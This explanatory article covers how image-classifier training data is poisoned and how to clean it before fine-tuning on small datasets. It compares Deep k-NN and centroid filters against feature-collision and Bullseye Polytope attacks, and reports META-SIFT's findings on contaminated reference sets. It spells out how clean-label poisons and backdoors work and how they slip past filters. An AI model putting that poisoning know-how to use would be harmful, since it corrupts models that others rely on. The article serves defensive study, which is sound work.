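# Cleaning contaminated data before fine-tuning a pre-trained image model when clean samples are scarce

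## How fine-tuning data becomes contaminated and what cleaning must achieve

Data sanitisation means finding the contaminated samples in a training set and removing, repairing or relabelling them before a model learns from them. Contamination is most serious for people who have few images and cannot be sure where those images came from. This is common in image classification, where a model gives each picture one label from a fixed list. People with small datasets usually download a network already trained on a very large image collection and adapt it with a few hundred or a few thousand labelled pictures of their own.

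### Pre-training and fine-tuning

Pre-training produces an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called the image's features. Similar images get similar features. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), the encoder learns from a large set of unlabelled images. Fine-tuning then trains it further for a particular task on a smaller, labelled dataset, called the downstream dataset.

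The classifier is h(x) = f(g(x)), where g is the encoder and f is the last few layers, which turn features into a label. Fine-tuning adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce the sum of ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ) over the downstream dataset, where ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer on image xᵢ with label yᵢ. The user chooses which weights to update. Full fine-tuning updates both f and g, while fine-tuning with a frozen encoder updates only f. One compromise, LoRA, keeps the original encoder weights fixed but trains small components inserted among them, and is among the options in the dental imaging benchmark *DinoDental* (2026). Terminology also varies. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning research, uses "fine-tuning" only for the frozen case.

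Freezing the encoder saves memory, which matters because many users' machines lack enough to compute updates for an entire large encoder. It also reduces accuracy less than one might expect. *An Empirical Study of Dataset Size Effects on Fine-Tuning Depth* (Will and Sarkodie, 2026) trained a standard network to tell pneumonia from normal chest X-rays, using between 128 and 4,186 training images. With 128 images, accuracy was 74.2% with the encoder frozen and 73.6% when its last two blocks were trained as well. With all 4,186, the figures were 85.4% and 90.9%. The study did not test full fine-tuning and ran few repeats, so gaps of a point or two mean little, but training more of the encoder brought no clear benefit on the smallest sets. Newer encoders strengthen the case for freezing. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports that one frozen encoder from Meta outscored specialised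 fine-tuned systems at object detection and at segmentation, the task of outlining regions of an image.

Freezing the encoder matters for cleaning because a frozen encoder doesn't learn from the downstream images, so contaminated ones can distort only the last layers.

### Why the datasets are small, and where they come from

Medical images are plentiful, but training data can still be scarce. *ImageNet, RadiologyNET, or RadImageNet?* (Kršul, Vičević and colleagues, 2026) notes that English hospitals recorded about 8.3 million CT scans in 2024/25, yet reliable labels need paid experts, and privacy rules limit what hospitals can share. One of the paper's test datasets was a set of 1,000 chest CT images in four classes from Kaggle, a data-sharing site. Removing duplicates left 944 images, of which about 660 were used for training. With all layers trained, a network called ResNet50 reached 52.6%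 accuracy when it started from random weights and 90.8% when it started from weights pre-trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million everyday photographs. A gain that large is a good reason to use a pre-trained model when only 660 images are available for training. *A Practical Study of Data Requirements for Self-Supervised Learning* highlights the early stages of a disease outbreak as a case where even unlabelled images are scarce.

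Collecting and labelling data is slow and expensive, so people take it from public repositories. On Hugging Face, one of the largest, anyone can upload a dataset or a model, and the documentation varies widely. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, 2024) examined 7,433 dataset descriptions on the site and found that 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded datasets had every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. A specialised dataset for an unusual task is more likely to have few or no downloads than to be among the top 100.

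Public datasets also include images from one another. *Dataset Collections* (2026) gathered 564,885 three-dimensional medical scans from Kaggle, Hugging Face and other public sources, and removing duplicates cut the total by 7.2%. Anyone who merges two such datasets may train on the same scan twice or test on a scan already used in training.

### What can be wrong with a training image

A training sample consists of an image and a label, and either or both can be bad. The simplest case is a wrong label on a sound image. *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (Whang, Roh and colleagues, 2021) cites wrong-label rates of 8% to 38% in several real datasets, with no attacker involved. Blur and colour noise change the image but leave the label correct. An attacker can also change both by altering an image and giving it a false label.

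That sorting describes the sample. A second one, by cause and effect, matters more for deciding how hard the sample will be to find.

**Accidental damage.** In *CleanPatrick*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025) audited 16,577 clinical photographs from two online dermatology atlases, in which the diagnoses came from captions. Medical crowd workers made 496,377 yes-or-no judgements, which, after statistical aggregation and expert review, gave 4% off-topic images, 21% near-duplicates and 32% label errors. Examples of off-topic images include a presentation slide that is mostly text and a fully clothed patient with no visible skin disease. The figure for label errors is high, though annotators agreed least on that category. Near-duplicates are a problem because the collection contains several copies of an image, even though each copy may be fine by itself.

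In a **triggerless targeted attack**, the attacker wants the trained model to misclassify one chosen, unmodified test image. For example, the attacker may want a road-sign classifier to read a particular photograph of a stop sign as a speed limit. The attacker collects ordinary speed-limit pictures and changes their pixels very slightly, until the encoder gives them features close to those of the stop-sign photograph. The pictures still look like speed-limit signs to a person, and their labels are still correct. When the last layers learn to classify that region of feature space as "speed limit", they classify the stop-sign photograph that way too. This technique, called feature collision, is one of several used for triggerless targeted attacks.

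A poison is a sample that an attacker has altered or added to change the trained model's behaviour. It is a clean-label poison if, as here, the image change is subtle and the label still looks correct. The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that an attacker who controls the labels need only insert a few mislabelled samples, which is why research on targeted attacks concentrates on the clean-label case.

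Public encoders help this attacker. If the victim freezes a known encoder, the attacker can compute each poison's exact features in advance, and training will not change them. How realistic this scenario is remains debatable. Zhang and colleagues assume that whoever poisons the dataset does not know which encoder the user will pick, whereas the standard feature-collision test gives the attacker the encoder.

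A backdoor is a learned rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a trigger pattern is present. BadNets, published in 2017, was the first such poisoning attack. It added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to the attacker's target class. After training, the model assigned any image with the patch to that class. Later attacks blended a faint trigger over the whole image or used real objects as triggers, such as sunglasses in photographs of faces. In clean-label backdoors, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class and changes no labels.

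To use a backdoor, the attacker must put the trigger in front of the camera or in the image file when the model is in use. A triggerless attack needs no further action, but it works only on the image that the attacker picked in advance. In both cases, the model performs normally on ordinary test images, so a user cannot tell from good test accuracy whether an attack is present. Attackers can also try to wreck a model's overall performance, but NIST regards those attacks as usually detectable through standard performance measures, and they play little part in what follows.

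### What cleaning is for

Sanitisation relies on bad samples being measurably different from good ones. An early method, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each sample in turn and leaves it out if adding it makes the model less accurate. A triggerless poison would pass that test easily, because it barely affects accuracy on anything but its target. Newer filters therefore use other evidence, often the samples' features.

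The most common treatment is to remove contaminated samples. The alternatives are to correct the label or to purify the image, which means altering it to remove the harmful change so that it can stay in the training set. These treatments are applied before training, unlike inference-time defences, which check or treat each new input once the model is in use.

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, set out three requirements for a cleaned dataset: the attack should fail, accuracy should stay close to what training on the original clean data would have given, and few images should be discarded. These requirements conflict, because a filter can defeat the attack by discarding nearly every image, but that leaves no useful model. A filter can therefore look much better than it is when only the attack's success rate is reported. In one of the tests by Han and colleagues, two filters each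 held an attack to 5% success on a training set of 50,000 images, but one discarded about 900 images and the other about 20,000.

A filter that discards many clean images may still leave enough to train on if the dataset has 50,000, but a small dataset has no images to spare. In Will and Sarkodie's chest X-ray experiment, reducing the training set from 1,024 images to 512 lowered the frozen encoder's accuracy from 84.8% to 78.2%.

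### How to measure it

Two measures describe the model after training. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which it gives the attacker's chosen answer. This rate depends on the details of how it is measured.

For a backdoor, each attack attempt is a test image with the trigger added. The formula in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), includes all such images. Zhang and colleagues count only those whose true class is not the attacker's target. That is the better practice, because a model without a backdoor should also assign images from the target class to that class. In a ten-class test with equal classes, including those images gives a clean model a success rate of about 10%.

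Each attempt at a triggerless attack requires a newly poisoned dataset and a newly trained model, and it tests only one target image, so researchers cannot run many. Han and colleagues ran 20 per setting, so one more success raises the success rate by five percentage points, for example from 0% to 5%.

The other three measures describe the filter itself. Recall is the share of all contaminated samples that it catches. The false positive rate is the share of clean samples that it wrongly flags, and removal precision is the share of removed samples that were contaminated. The last two are easy to confuse because papers sometimes use the same name for different quantities. In one test, Han and colleagues removed about 897 images, including about 480 of the 500 poisons, so recall was about 96% and removal precision was about 54%. They report a false positive rate of about 46%, which is the share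 of removed images that were clean (about 417 of 897). Under the definition used here, the rate is about 0.8%, because the dataset contained 49,500 clean images. Their 46% is therefore not comparable with rates that other papers calculate as a share of all clean samples.

### Few images, or few images known to be clean

"Limited clean data" can mean two things, which papers often conflate. The downstream dataset may be small, for example 660 CT images with no more available. Or the dataset may be large but contain only a handful of verified images. These form a clean reference set (papers often say "base set"), which a filter uses to evaluate the rest.

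Verified data is scarce because a clean-label poison looks right, so a quick glance won't catch it. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected samples from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisons with altered images and unchanged labels. Their own method uses 22 verified images, 20 clean and two poisoned, while the defences they compare it with on this point require 100, 1,000 or, in one case, 10,000. Zhang and colleagues assume the hardest case, in which the user has no separate clean set.

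But Han and colleagues used their 22 verified images alongside 50,000 unverified ones, so their experiment provides little evidence about what happens when images of any kind are scarce, rather than just verified ones. Much of the literature has the same limitation because the standard benchmarks are large. If the same requirements were applied to the chest CT dataset, a reference set of 100 images would be about 15% of the training images, and one of 1,000 would be larger than the entire dataset.

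The size of the dataset itself probably matters too. A dataset of 660 images split over four classes has about 165 per class. If 1% of the dataset is poisoned, that is six or seven images, which is not much for a method that looks for a cluster or an unusual direction in the features. NIST observes that sanitisation works better when the attacker controls a fairly large fraction of the data. A filter that does well with few verified images and 50,000 others therefore still needs to be tested on 600.

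### A worked example with 600 images

Take a downstream dataset of 600 images, of which 12 are contaminated, and a filter with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate. Both numbers sound respectable. The expected result is this (fractions appear because these are averages):

| | Flagged | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated | 10.8 | 1.2 | 12 |
| Clean | 29.4 | 558.6 | 588 |
| All images | 40.2 | 559.8 | 600 |

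The filter removes about 40 images, of which about 11 are contaminated and about 29 are clean. Its removal precision is therefore 10.8 / 40.2, or about 27%.

The cause is the base rate, the share of images that are contaminated before filtering. Clean images outnumber contaminated ones by 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging a small share of the clean images produces more flags than correctly flagging most of the contaminated ones. With recall r, false positive rate q and contaminated share p, removal precision is rp / (rp + q(1 − p)). If 60 of the 600 images were contaminated instead of 12, the same filter would have a precision of 67%. To reach 90% precision with only 12 contaminated images and the same recall, the filter would need a false positive rate of about 0.2%, which means wrongly flagging roughly one clean image in the whole dataset.

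Whether 27% is acceptable depends on what the user does with the 40 images. Deleting them all removes 5% of the clean data and leaves about one contaminated image behind. That may be acceptable if the clean losses are spread evenly over the classes, but it is a poor choice if most of them come from a class that had only 30 images. The user could also check the 40 by hand and put the good ones back. This works for obvious contamination, such as a slide of text among skin photographs, but it is risky for clean-label poisons because a reviewer who cannot see the alteration will put those back too.

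## Five poisons among 500 images: filtering by neighbours and by distance

Some filters need no verified images. They run each training image through the pre-trained encoder and look for images whose features don't fit their label. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers tested two such filters, one based on neighbours and the other on distance from the class average, on a fine-tuning set of 500 images. The tests are old for the field, but few later ones use such a small dataset.

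### How the poisons work

In the 500-image tests, the target was a photograph of a frog, and the attacker wanted the model to classify it as a ship. The poisons were correctly labelled pictures of ships. In feature collision, each poison has nearly the same features as the frog photograph, as in the earlier example of the speed-limit and stop signs.

Features that match in one network may not match in another, so feature collision usually fails when the attacker is wrong about which encoder the victim uses. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that is less sensitive to such differences because it surrounds the target with several poisons instead of placing each one on top of it.

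Surrounding the target works because the last layer is linear. Let s(z) be the layer's score for "ship" minus its score for "frog" on an image with features z, so that s(z) = w·z + b for some learned weights w and constant b. Suppose the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features, z = c₁z₁ + … + cₙzₙ, where the coefficients c are non-negative and add up to 1. Then s(z) = c₁s(z₁) + … + cₙs(zₙ). If the layer scores every poison higher as a ship than as a frog, s(z) is a weighted average of positive numbers, so the target also scores higher as a ship.

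An earlier attack, Convex Polytope, used the same fact but stopped adjusting the poisons once the target was inside the shape they formed. The target often ended up near the edge, where a small difference between the attacker's network and the victim's could put it outside. Bullseye Polytope places the target near the centre.

The argument depends on the last layer learning to classify the poisons as ships, but with five poisons, the fine-tuned networks classified only about 84% of them that way. Aghakhani and colleagues found that attacks failed mainly because clean frog pictures lay close to the target and kept the network classifying that region as frog. Adding poisons helps the attacker overcome this. The attack's success rate rose from 28% with three poisons to 42.5% with five and 57.75% with ten, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed near 92%.

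Those rates are for an attacker whose networks were similar to the victim's encoder and trained on the same images. When the attacker's networks had learned from different images, both polytope attacks succeeded only 20–25% of the time. Knowing the exact encoder makes an even larger difference, and an attacker may know it if the victim uses a public one. In a separate benchmark with 2,500 fine-tuning images, 25 poisons and fainter alterations, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker had the victim's frozen encoder, and 10% when the victim's network had the same design but different weights. Feature collision succeeded 22% and 6% of the time, respectively.

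Attack success also depends on the target image. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, tested both attacks on a frozen encoder with 250 images per class. The attacks succeeded much less often against test images that a clean model classifies confidently and consistently than against images that are difficult for it to classify. An average of 42.5% can therefore include some targets that are easy to attack and others that are nearly immune.

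### The two filters

Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, proposed the neighbour filter. Deep k-NN has four steps:

1. Compute the features of every image in the downstream dataset.
2. For each image, find the k other images with the nearest features, using ordinary straight-line distance.
3. Count the labels of those k neighbours.
4. Keep the image if its own label is the commonest, or tied for commonest. Otherwise remove it.

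The centroid filter, which Peri and colleagues adapted from older defences as a comparison, looks at one class at a time:

1. Average the features of all the images in the class. This average is the centroid.
2. Measure how far each image's features are from the centroid.
3. Remove a fixed fraction of the class, for example 10%, starting with the farthest image.

Both filters exploit the same weakness in the attack. A ship picture with frog-like features is far from the average ship, and its neighbours are mostly frogs. The attacker cannot easily avoid this, because the poison works by being close to the target.

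Deep k-NN can remove two images or 200, depending on how many have labels that don't match their neighbours' labels, whereas the centroid filter removes a fraction that the user chooses, even if the dataset contains no poisons.

### The original test

Peri and colleagues first tested the filters against feature collision on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 50,000 training images in ten equal classes. They made 16 batches of 50 poisons and filtered each batch separately. With k = 5,000, Deep k-NN found 799 of the 800 poisons and removed 0.6% of the clean images, and none of the attacks succeeded afterwards. The centroid filter, set to remove 1% of each class, found only 395 of them. A 1% cut removes about 50 images from the class that holds the poisons, enough to catch a whole batch, so many of the poisons were evidently not among the images farthest from their class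 centroid.

The filter caught 799 of 800 poisons, but it also removed 0.6% of the clean images. If it ran over all 50,000 training images, as the choice of k implies, that would be about 300 clean images for each batch of 50 poisons, and only about 14% of the removed images would be poisons. Losing 300 images hardly matters in a set of 50,000, and test accuracy was 74.6% with either filter. The test was also easy in one respect, because the encoder had already learned to separate these ten classes by training on clean CIFAR-10 data.

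The same paper includes a test on a small dataset. The researchers pre-trained networks on 48,000 CIFAR-10 images, set aside 500 others for fine-tuning, and placed five Convex Polytope poisons among the 500. Over 102 such batches, Deep k-NN with k = 50 found all 510 poisons and removed 4.3% of the clean images. The centroid filter found 509 poisons and removed 9.1% of the clean images.

In this experiment's control, removing a random tenth of the images caught only 47 of the 510 poisons but stopped a third of the attacks. Attacks can therefore fail even when most poisons remain, so a fall in attack success is weak evidence that a filter has found the poisons. Han and colleagues later saw a similar result with 500 poisons among 50,000 images. Deep k-NN missed most of the feature collision and Bullseye Polytope poisons but still cut attack success to between 0% and 20%.

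### Fifty images per class

Aghakhani and colleagues repeated the 500-image test with Bullseye Polytope, which is harder to filter. The dataset had 50 images in each of ten classes, and the poisons replaced some of the ship images. The encoder was frozen. Each result below is an average over 400 attempts, with 50 target frogs for each of eight networks, so a success rate of 0.25% means one attempt succeeded.

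| Poisons | Filter | Images removed | Poisons caught | Clean images lost | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 42.5% |
| 5 | Deep k-NN, k = 10 | 26.4 | 5.0 | 21.4 | 0% |
| 5 | Centroid, 10% of each class | 50 | 5.0 | 45.0 | 0.25% |
| 10 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 57.75% |
| 10 | Deep k-NN, k = 10 | 28.3 | 6.5 | 21.8 | 26.5% |
| 10 | Deep k-NN, k = 22 | 31.2 | 9.9 | 21.3 | 0.25% |
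| 10 | Centroid, 10% of each class | 50 | 5.0 | 45.0 | 37.5% |
| 10 | Centroid, 20% of each class | 100 | 9.9 | 90.1 | 0.25% |

With suitable settings, both filters stop the attack, but most of the images they remove are clean. Deep k-NN removes about 26 images to catch five poisons, a removal precision of 19%. With ten poisons and k = 22, it removes about 31, and precision rises to 32%. Precision rises almost entirely because there are more poisons to find, since the filter removes about 21 clean images in all three Deep k-NN rows.

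That steady loss of 21 images suggests they have little to do with the attack. The encoder probably places them among images of another class anyway, as it might with an unusual bird that resembles the aeroplanes. If so, Deep k-NN should remove about the same number from a clean dataset, or 4% of the data.

In this test the poisons were almost always the ships farthest from the ship centroid, so the centroid filter caught one poison when it removed one image per class, two when it removed two per class, and so on up to nine. But the user doesn't know which class the attacker chose, so the filter has to remove as many images from each of the other nine classes, where every image is clean. Catching five poisons therefore means removing 50 images, and catching ten means removing 100. Removing 90 left an attack success rate of 3%. With ten equal classes and poisons in only one of them, the filter's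 precision cannot exceed 10%, and with more classes the limit is lower.

Neither filter seems to have reduced accuracy much. In the Convex Polytope version of the test, Peri and colleagues measured 93.9% accuracy after Deep k-NN and 93.4% after the centroid filter. Most users would probably lose more accuracy, because these encoders had already learned the same ten classes from 48,000 labelled images and depended little on the 500 fine-tuning images. An encoder trained on everyday photographs and adapted to chest scans would have to learn the new classes entirely from the new images. It would also probably separate those classes less cleanly, which would lead Deep k-NN to remove more good images.

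Frogs and ships are also easy to tell apart. Aghakhani and colleagues ran the attack on all 90 pairs of classes, and it succeeded 40.83% of the time on average, compared with 47.25% for this pair under the same settings. They didn't repeat the filtering tests on the other pairs. The filters could work less well on cats and dogs, whose features overlap even without an attack.

The poisons in these tests carried noticeable noise, which a careful reviewer might spot. With alterations about a third as strong, the distortion was much less visible and, without a defence, the attack still succeeded 33% of the time.

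### Removing 40% of the data and stopping almost nothing

The centroid filter failed when Aghakhani and colleagues raised the number of poisons to 25. Removing 40% of the dataset only lowered the attack's success rate from 75% to 70%.

A 40% cut takes 20 images from each class of 50. If the poisons replaced ships as before, 25 of the 50 ships were poisons, so even a perfect ranking would have left five. The ranking was probably far from perfect, because half the pictures labelled "ship" had features near the frog, which pulls the ship centroid towards the poisons and makes them look less unusual. Peri and colleagues warn about this problem for classes with few images.

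Meanwhile, the filter was removing clean images from every other class, including 20 of the 50 frogs. Clean frogs near the target make the attack fail, so removing them helps the attacker. Removing clean images also increases the remaining poisons' share of the data the last layer learns from. If 15 of the 25 poisons survived, they would make up 15 of the 300 remaining images, or 5%, the same share as before filtering, and the user would have lost 190 clean images.

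Deep k-NN coped much better with 25 poisons. It caught all of them once k reached about 50.

### Why the vote needs enough neighbours

Deep k-NN's results depend heavily on k because k sets how many neighbours vote on each image. With ten poisons, the attack still worked 26.5% of the time at k = 10, but almost never at k = 22.

Suppose n poisons, all labelled "ship", are bunched tightly around the target. Each poison's nearest neighbours are then the other n − 1 poisons. Since the filter keeps an image whose label ties for most common, it removes a poison only if at least n other neighbours share a different label. So k must be at least (n − 1) + n = 2n − 1, which is 9 for five poisons and 19 for ten. The experimental results match this closely. With five poisons, attack success was 1.25% at k = 8 and zero at k = 10. With ten, it was 3% at k = 18 and 0.25% at k = 22.

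Peri and colleagues recommend the slightly stricter rule that k should exceed 2n. The user doesn't know n but can choose a large k. In their tests on 500 images, the filter continued to stop every attack as k grew. A k of 50 to 100, or one to two times the size of the largest class, gave the best balance between catching poisons and keeping clean images.

Too large a k also causes problems. In a class of 50, only 49 other images share an image's label. If k is 499, so that every other image in the dataset counts as a neighbour, those 49 are outnumbered by the 50 images of any other class, and the filter deletes every image. Accuracy suffered well before that point, dipping slightly when k passed twice the class size and falling sharply beyond four times.

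### When the vote gives the wrong answer

The counting argument requires at least n clean images from the target's true class. Eight clean frog images cannot outvote nine poisons. Aghakhani and colleagues found that when the poisons outnumbered the images in the target's class, most of them passed the filter and the attack still worked. Small datasets make this easier for the attacker, who would need thousands of poisons to defeat the filter for a class of 5,000 images but only a dozen or so for a rare diagnosis with a dozen examples.

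Even a few poisons can get past the filter if the target's class is small and k is large. Peri and colleagues reduced the number of frogs while keeping 50 images in every other class, with five poisons and k = 100. The filter became less reliable once the frogs fell below 70% of the size of the other classes, or 35 images. Frogs still outnumbered poisons seven to one at that point, so the poisons alone cannot explain the failure. The likely reason is that a poison's 100 nearest neighbours include many clean ships, whose votes support the poison's label. A large k therefore guards against many poisons but makes small classes harder to protect.

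To fix this, they copied the frog pictures until the class was as large as the others and then ran the filter, which restored nearly perfect protection. But they tested this only with a small target class. If the attacker had put the poisons in a small class, balancing the dataset would have copied the poisons too, and each poison's nearest neighbours would be its own copies, all with the same label. A user who copies images to balance the classes should therefore at least exclude an image's own copies from its neighbour vote.

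The vote is also less effective when the target belongs to none of the classes in the dataset. An attacker might want a system that recognises ten kinds of object to accept an eleventh as one of them. Aghakhani and colleagues tested this with photographs of flowers, which CIFAR-10 doesn't include, and again tried to get them labelled "ship". At k = 50, which had fully stopped the attack on frogs, 66% of the attacks on flowers still succeeded.

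With 25 poisons and k = 50, a poison near the flower may have 24 other poisons and 26 clean images as neighbours. If the clean images were all frogs, "frog" would win. But around a flower they may be a mixture of frogs, birds and deer, which splits their votes, so "ship" wins with 24 even though most of the neighbours have other labels. Stopping the attack completely required a k above 150 and removing more than 70 images, about 45 of them clean.

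The user could instead require an outright majority, removing any image that shares its label with fewer than half of its neighbours. That would catch the poisons in this example but also remove more clean images that lie where several classes meet. Neither paper tested this rule.

### Newer encoders

Researchers now use neighbour voting mostly to find wrong labels. *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (2021) applies essentially the same rule and warns that it may not be robust when the features are poor. If an image's true class is only slightly more common among its neighbours than a wrong one, chance can decide the vote. Better features should therefore help, and results so far support this. In *LEMoN* (2024), neighbour voting on features from CLIP, an encoder trained on images and their captions, outperformed voting based on CLIP's own class predictions.

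Accidental errors and deliberate poisons need different values of k. *An Embedding is Worth a Thousand Noisy Labels* (2024) cites earlier work that found about ten neighbours suitable for detecting wrong labels. Ten votes are enough for errors scattered through a dataset because they are rarely neighbours, whereas poisons aimed at one target tend to be. According to the same paper, simple voting can work less well when wrong labels are very common. The paper used DINOv2, an encoder Meta trained on unlabelled images.

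*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the encoder matters. Dey and Islam studied a backdoor that changes only the labels, in this case 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000. In one version, the attacker mostly relabelled dogs as cats, so that the trained model would classify dogs with the trigger as cats. Their filter scored each image by the share of its 20 nearest neighbours that had a different label.

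The researchers kept the scoring method fixed and changed only the encoder. They measured the chance that a mislabelled image scores higher than a correctly labelled one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. This was 0.546 with features from a network trained on the poisoned labels and 0.967 with a frozen DINOv2 encoder. The first network had learned to fit the wrong labels, so its features placed the mislabelled dogs among the cats. The network's design was not the cause, because a network of the same design trained on correct labels reached 0.995.

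Anyone who plans to fine-tune the whole model should therefore run the filter on the encoder's original features, before fine-tuning lets the suspect labels change them. The choice of encoder also matters, because an attacker builds clean-label poisons for a particular one. An altered ship that resembles a frog in one encoder may have ordinary ship features in another, and a filter that uses the second encoder would miss it, so the safest choice is the encoder that the user is about to fine-tune.

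Even with DINOv2, a score of 0.967 didn't mean good protection. After Dey and Islam deleted the 2,728 most suspicious images and retrained, the dog-to-cat backdoor still worked 53.6% of the time, down from about 95%. On an easier pair, trucks and deer, deleting 2,981 images cut attack success from nearly 100% to 8.6%. The 0.967 score reflects the ranking of all 50,000 images, but the user deletes only the top few per cent, and with 20 neighbours many of those images have the same suspicion score.

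A filter based on class averages did better on the same features. It checks whether another class's average matches an image better than its own class's does, whereas the older centroid filter measures only the distance to the image's own class average. About 92% of the images matched their own class best and received a score of zero, so the filter did not have to delete equally from every class. With the same number of deletions, it left attack success at 25.7% for dogs and cats and 0.2% for trucks and deer. To catch 90% of the wrong labels, it had to delete 69 clean images in the truck-and-deer test and 2,082 in the dog-and-cat test, about thirty times as many, because dogs and cats resemble each other more than trucks and deer do.

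That version of the centroid filter looks promising for small datasets, but the evidence comes from a large one. Dey and Islam computed each average from about 5,000 images per class and trained the final model from scratch. With 50 images per class, each average would be less reliable, and a few poisons could move it further. Their attack also left every image unaltered, so the experiment does not test altered ship images built to fool DINOv2. Published tests of either filter against such poisons, on a few hundred images with a recent encoder, are hard to find. The 500-image experiments are still the closest match, though their encoders had already seen 4,800 examples of every class.

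## Finding a clean reference set inside a contaminated dataset: META-SIFT

Deep k-NN and the centroid filter compare the images in a dataset only with one another. Many other defences need a clean reference set. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 backdoor defences and called access to clean training data unrealistic for people who take models from public sites. Their experiments still assume that the defender has a clean set, because that is the standard assumption in the field.

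Someone whose images all come from one unverified source has no clean reference set and must find one inside the dataset. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) studied how pure that set has to be and proposed a way to select it.

### What the reference set is for

Neural Cleanse uses a reference set of clean images to find and remove backdoors in a trained model. It searches for a small pattern that, when pasted onto these images, makes the model assign them all to one class. It then trains the model further on images carrying the pattern, with their correct labels, so that the model learns to ignore it. I-BAU, another repair method, works in a similar way. Both methods need the labels in the reference set to be correct. If the set contains a dog photograph with the attacker's trigger and the label "cat", the repair trains the model to associate the trigger with "cat", which is the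 backdoor it was meant to remove.

Newer filters have the same requirement. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses 30 clean images per class. For each training image, the filter finds the weighted average of the class's clean reference features that is closest to the image's own features, then subtracts that average from the image's features. Ordinary differences, such as those between brown dogs and white dogs, mostly cancel because the references include both. If many of the remainders in a class point in the same direction, a shared trigger is a likely cause.

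On three standard datasets, this filter caught over 99.5% of poisons on average and wrongly flagged under 2% of clean images. But a triggered image among the references would probably weaken it, because the filter could use that image to reconstruct the other poisons, leaving little remainder to detect. Thirty images per class is also a lot for a small dataset. In the chest CT example, it would be 18% of the training images.

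### How little contamination it takes

Zeng and colleagues took five defences that rely on a reference set and put bad images into it.

| Defence and measure | Reference images | Result with a clean set | Bad images in the set | Result with those images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency-based detector: poisons caught | 100 | 99.95% | 1 | 3.11% |
| MNTD: separation of backdoored from clean models (50% is guessing) | 1,000 | 99.92% | 10 | 62.78% |
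| Neural Cleanse: attack success after repair | 1,000 | 18.83% | 30 | 62.67% |
| I-BAU: attack success after repair | 1,000 | 12.58% | 8 | 81.82% |
| MW-Net: accuracy after training with 20% wrong labels | 100 | 91.18% | 20 | 81.84% |

The frequency-based detector looks for traces that triggers leave in an image's frequency spectrum. A single poisoned image among its 100 references made it miss almost every other poisoned image. With eight bad images in 1,000, I-BAU barely reduced the attack's success rate, which was about 97% with no defence.

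In Zeng and colleagues' results, only I-BAU strictly fits their summary that performance deteriorates dramatically with less than 1% of the reference set poisoned. MW-Net, which handles wrong labels, lost about nine points of accuracy when a fifth of its references were mislabelled, and still did better than no defence.

The 3.11% figure also depends on the test conditions. In another test of the same detector, the researchers drew 100 reference images at random from a dataset with 5% poisons, so each set contained about five poisoned images. The detector caught 45% of BadNets poisons and between 0.2% and 53% of those from four other attacks. These rates are still poor, but they suggest that the damage depends on which poisoned images enter the reference set as well as how many.

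A larger reference set does not necessarily solve the problem. *GARD* (2026) describes a repair method for models trained on images and text that uses 20 clean images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Adding one triggered image to those 20,000 under the attacker's target label raised attack success from 0.82% to 19.03%, and adding two raised it to 68.68%. The triggered images made up about 5% and 9% of the target class, which probably matters more than their tiny share of the whole set. Clean accuracy stayed near 60–61%, so a user could not have detected the problem from accuracy alone.

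Some methods are less sensitive to contamination in their trusted images. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), a detector's score fell only from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of its trusted images carried the attacker's trigger. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Contaminating 1% of the trusted images with a different trigger had no effect.

Verifying fewer images might reduce the risk, but a smaller set may be less useful. Han and colleagues cite De-Pois, a defence whose accuracy fell from roughly 0.9 to 0.7 as the verified share of the training data shrank from 20% towards 0.5%.

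Choosing the references at random is too risky even when poisons are rare. In the earlier example of 600 images, 12 of them contaminated, a random selection of 60 has about a 28% chance of containing no contaminated images. For a large dataset with 1% poisons, the chance is about 37% for 100 references and practically zero for 1,000.

### Asking people to choose

The study of 48 professional annotators mentioned earlier comes from the same paper. Zeng and colleagues made one dataset for each of 16 attacks. Each dataset had 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 10% of them poisoned. They recruited the annotators from three data-labelling companies and assigned three to each dataset. Each annotator inspected only one dataset, so they couldn't learn from an earlier one. The annotators saw each image with its label and judged whether the image was clean and matched the label.

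| What the attacker changed | Attacks | Poisons missed |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 8.33% |
| Image and label | 10 | 10.8% |
| Image only | 5 | over 86% |

The annotators also flagged 9.13% of the clean images as poisoned. Someone who flagged a tenth of the images at random would miss about 90% of the poisons, so the annotators did only slightly better than chance in the last row, where the labels were correct.

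If the inspectors flagged clean images at the same 9.13% rate in every dataset, they would keep about 818 of the 900 clean images. If they also kept 86 of the 100 image-only poisons, the poisoned share of the approved images would be 9.5%, only slightly below the original 10%. For attacks that changed both the image and the label, the share would fall to about 1.3%, which is still more contamination than I-BAU could tolerate.

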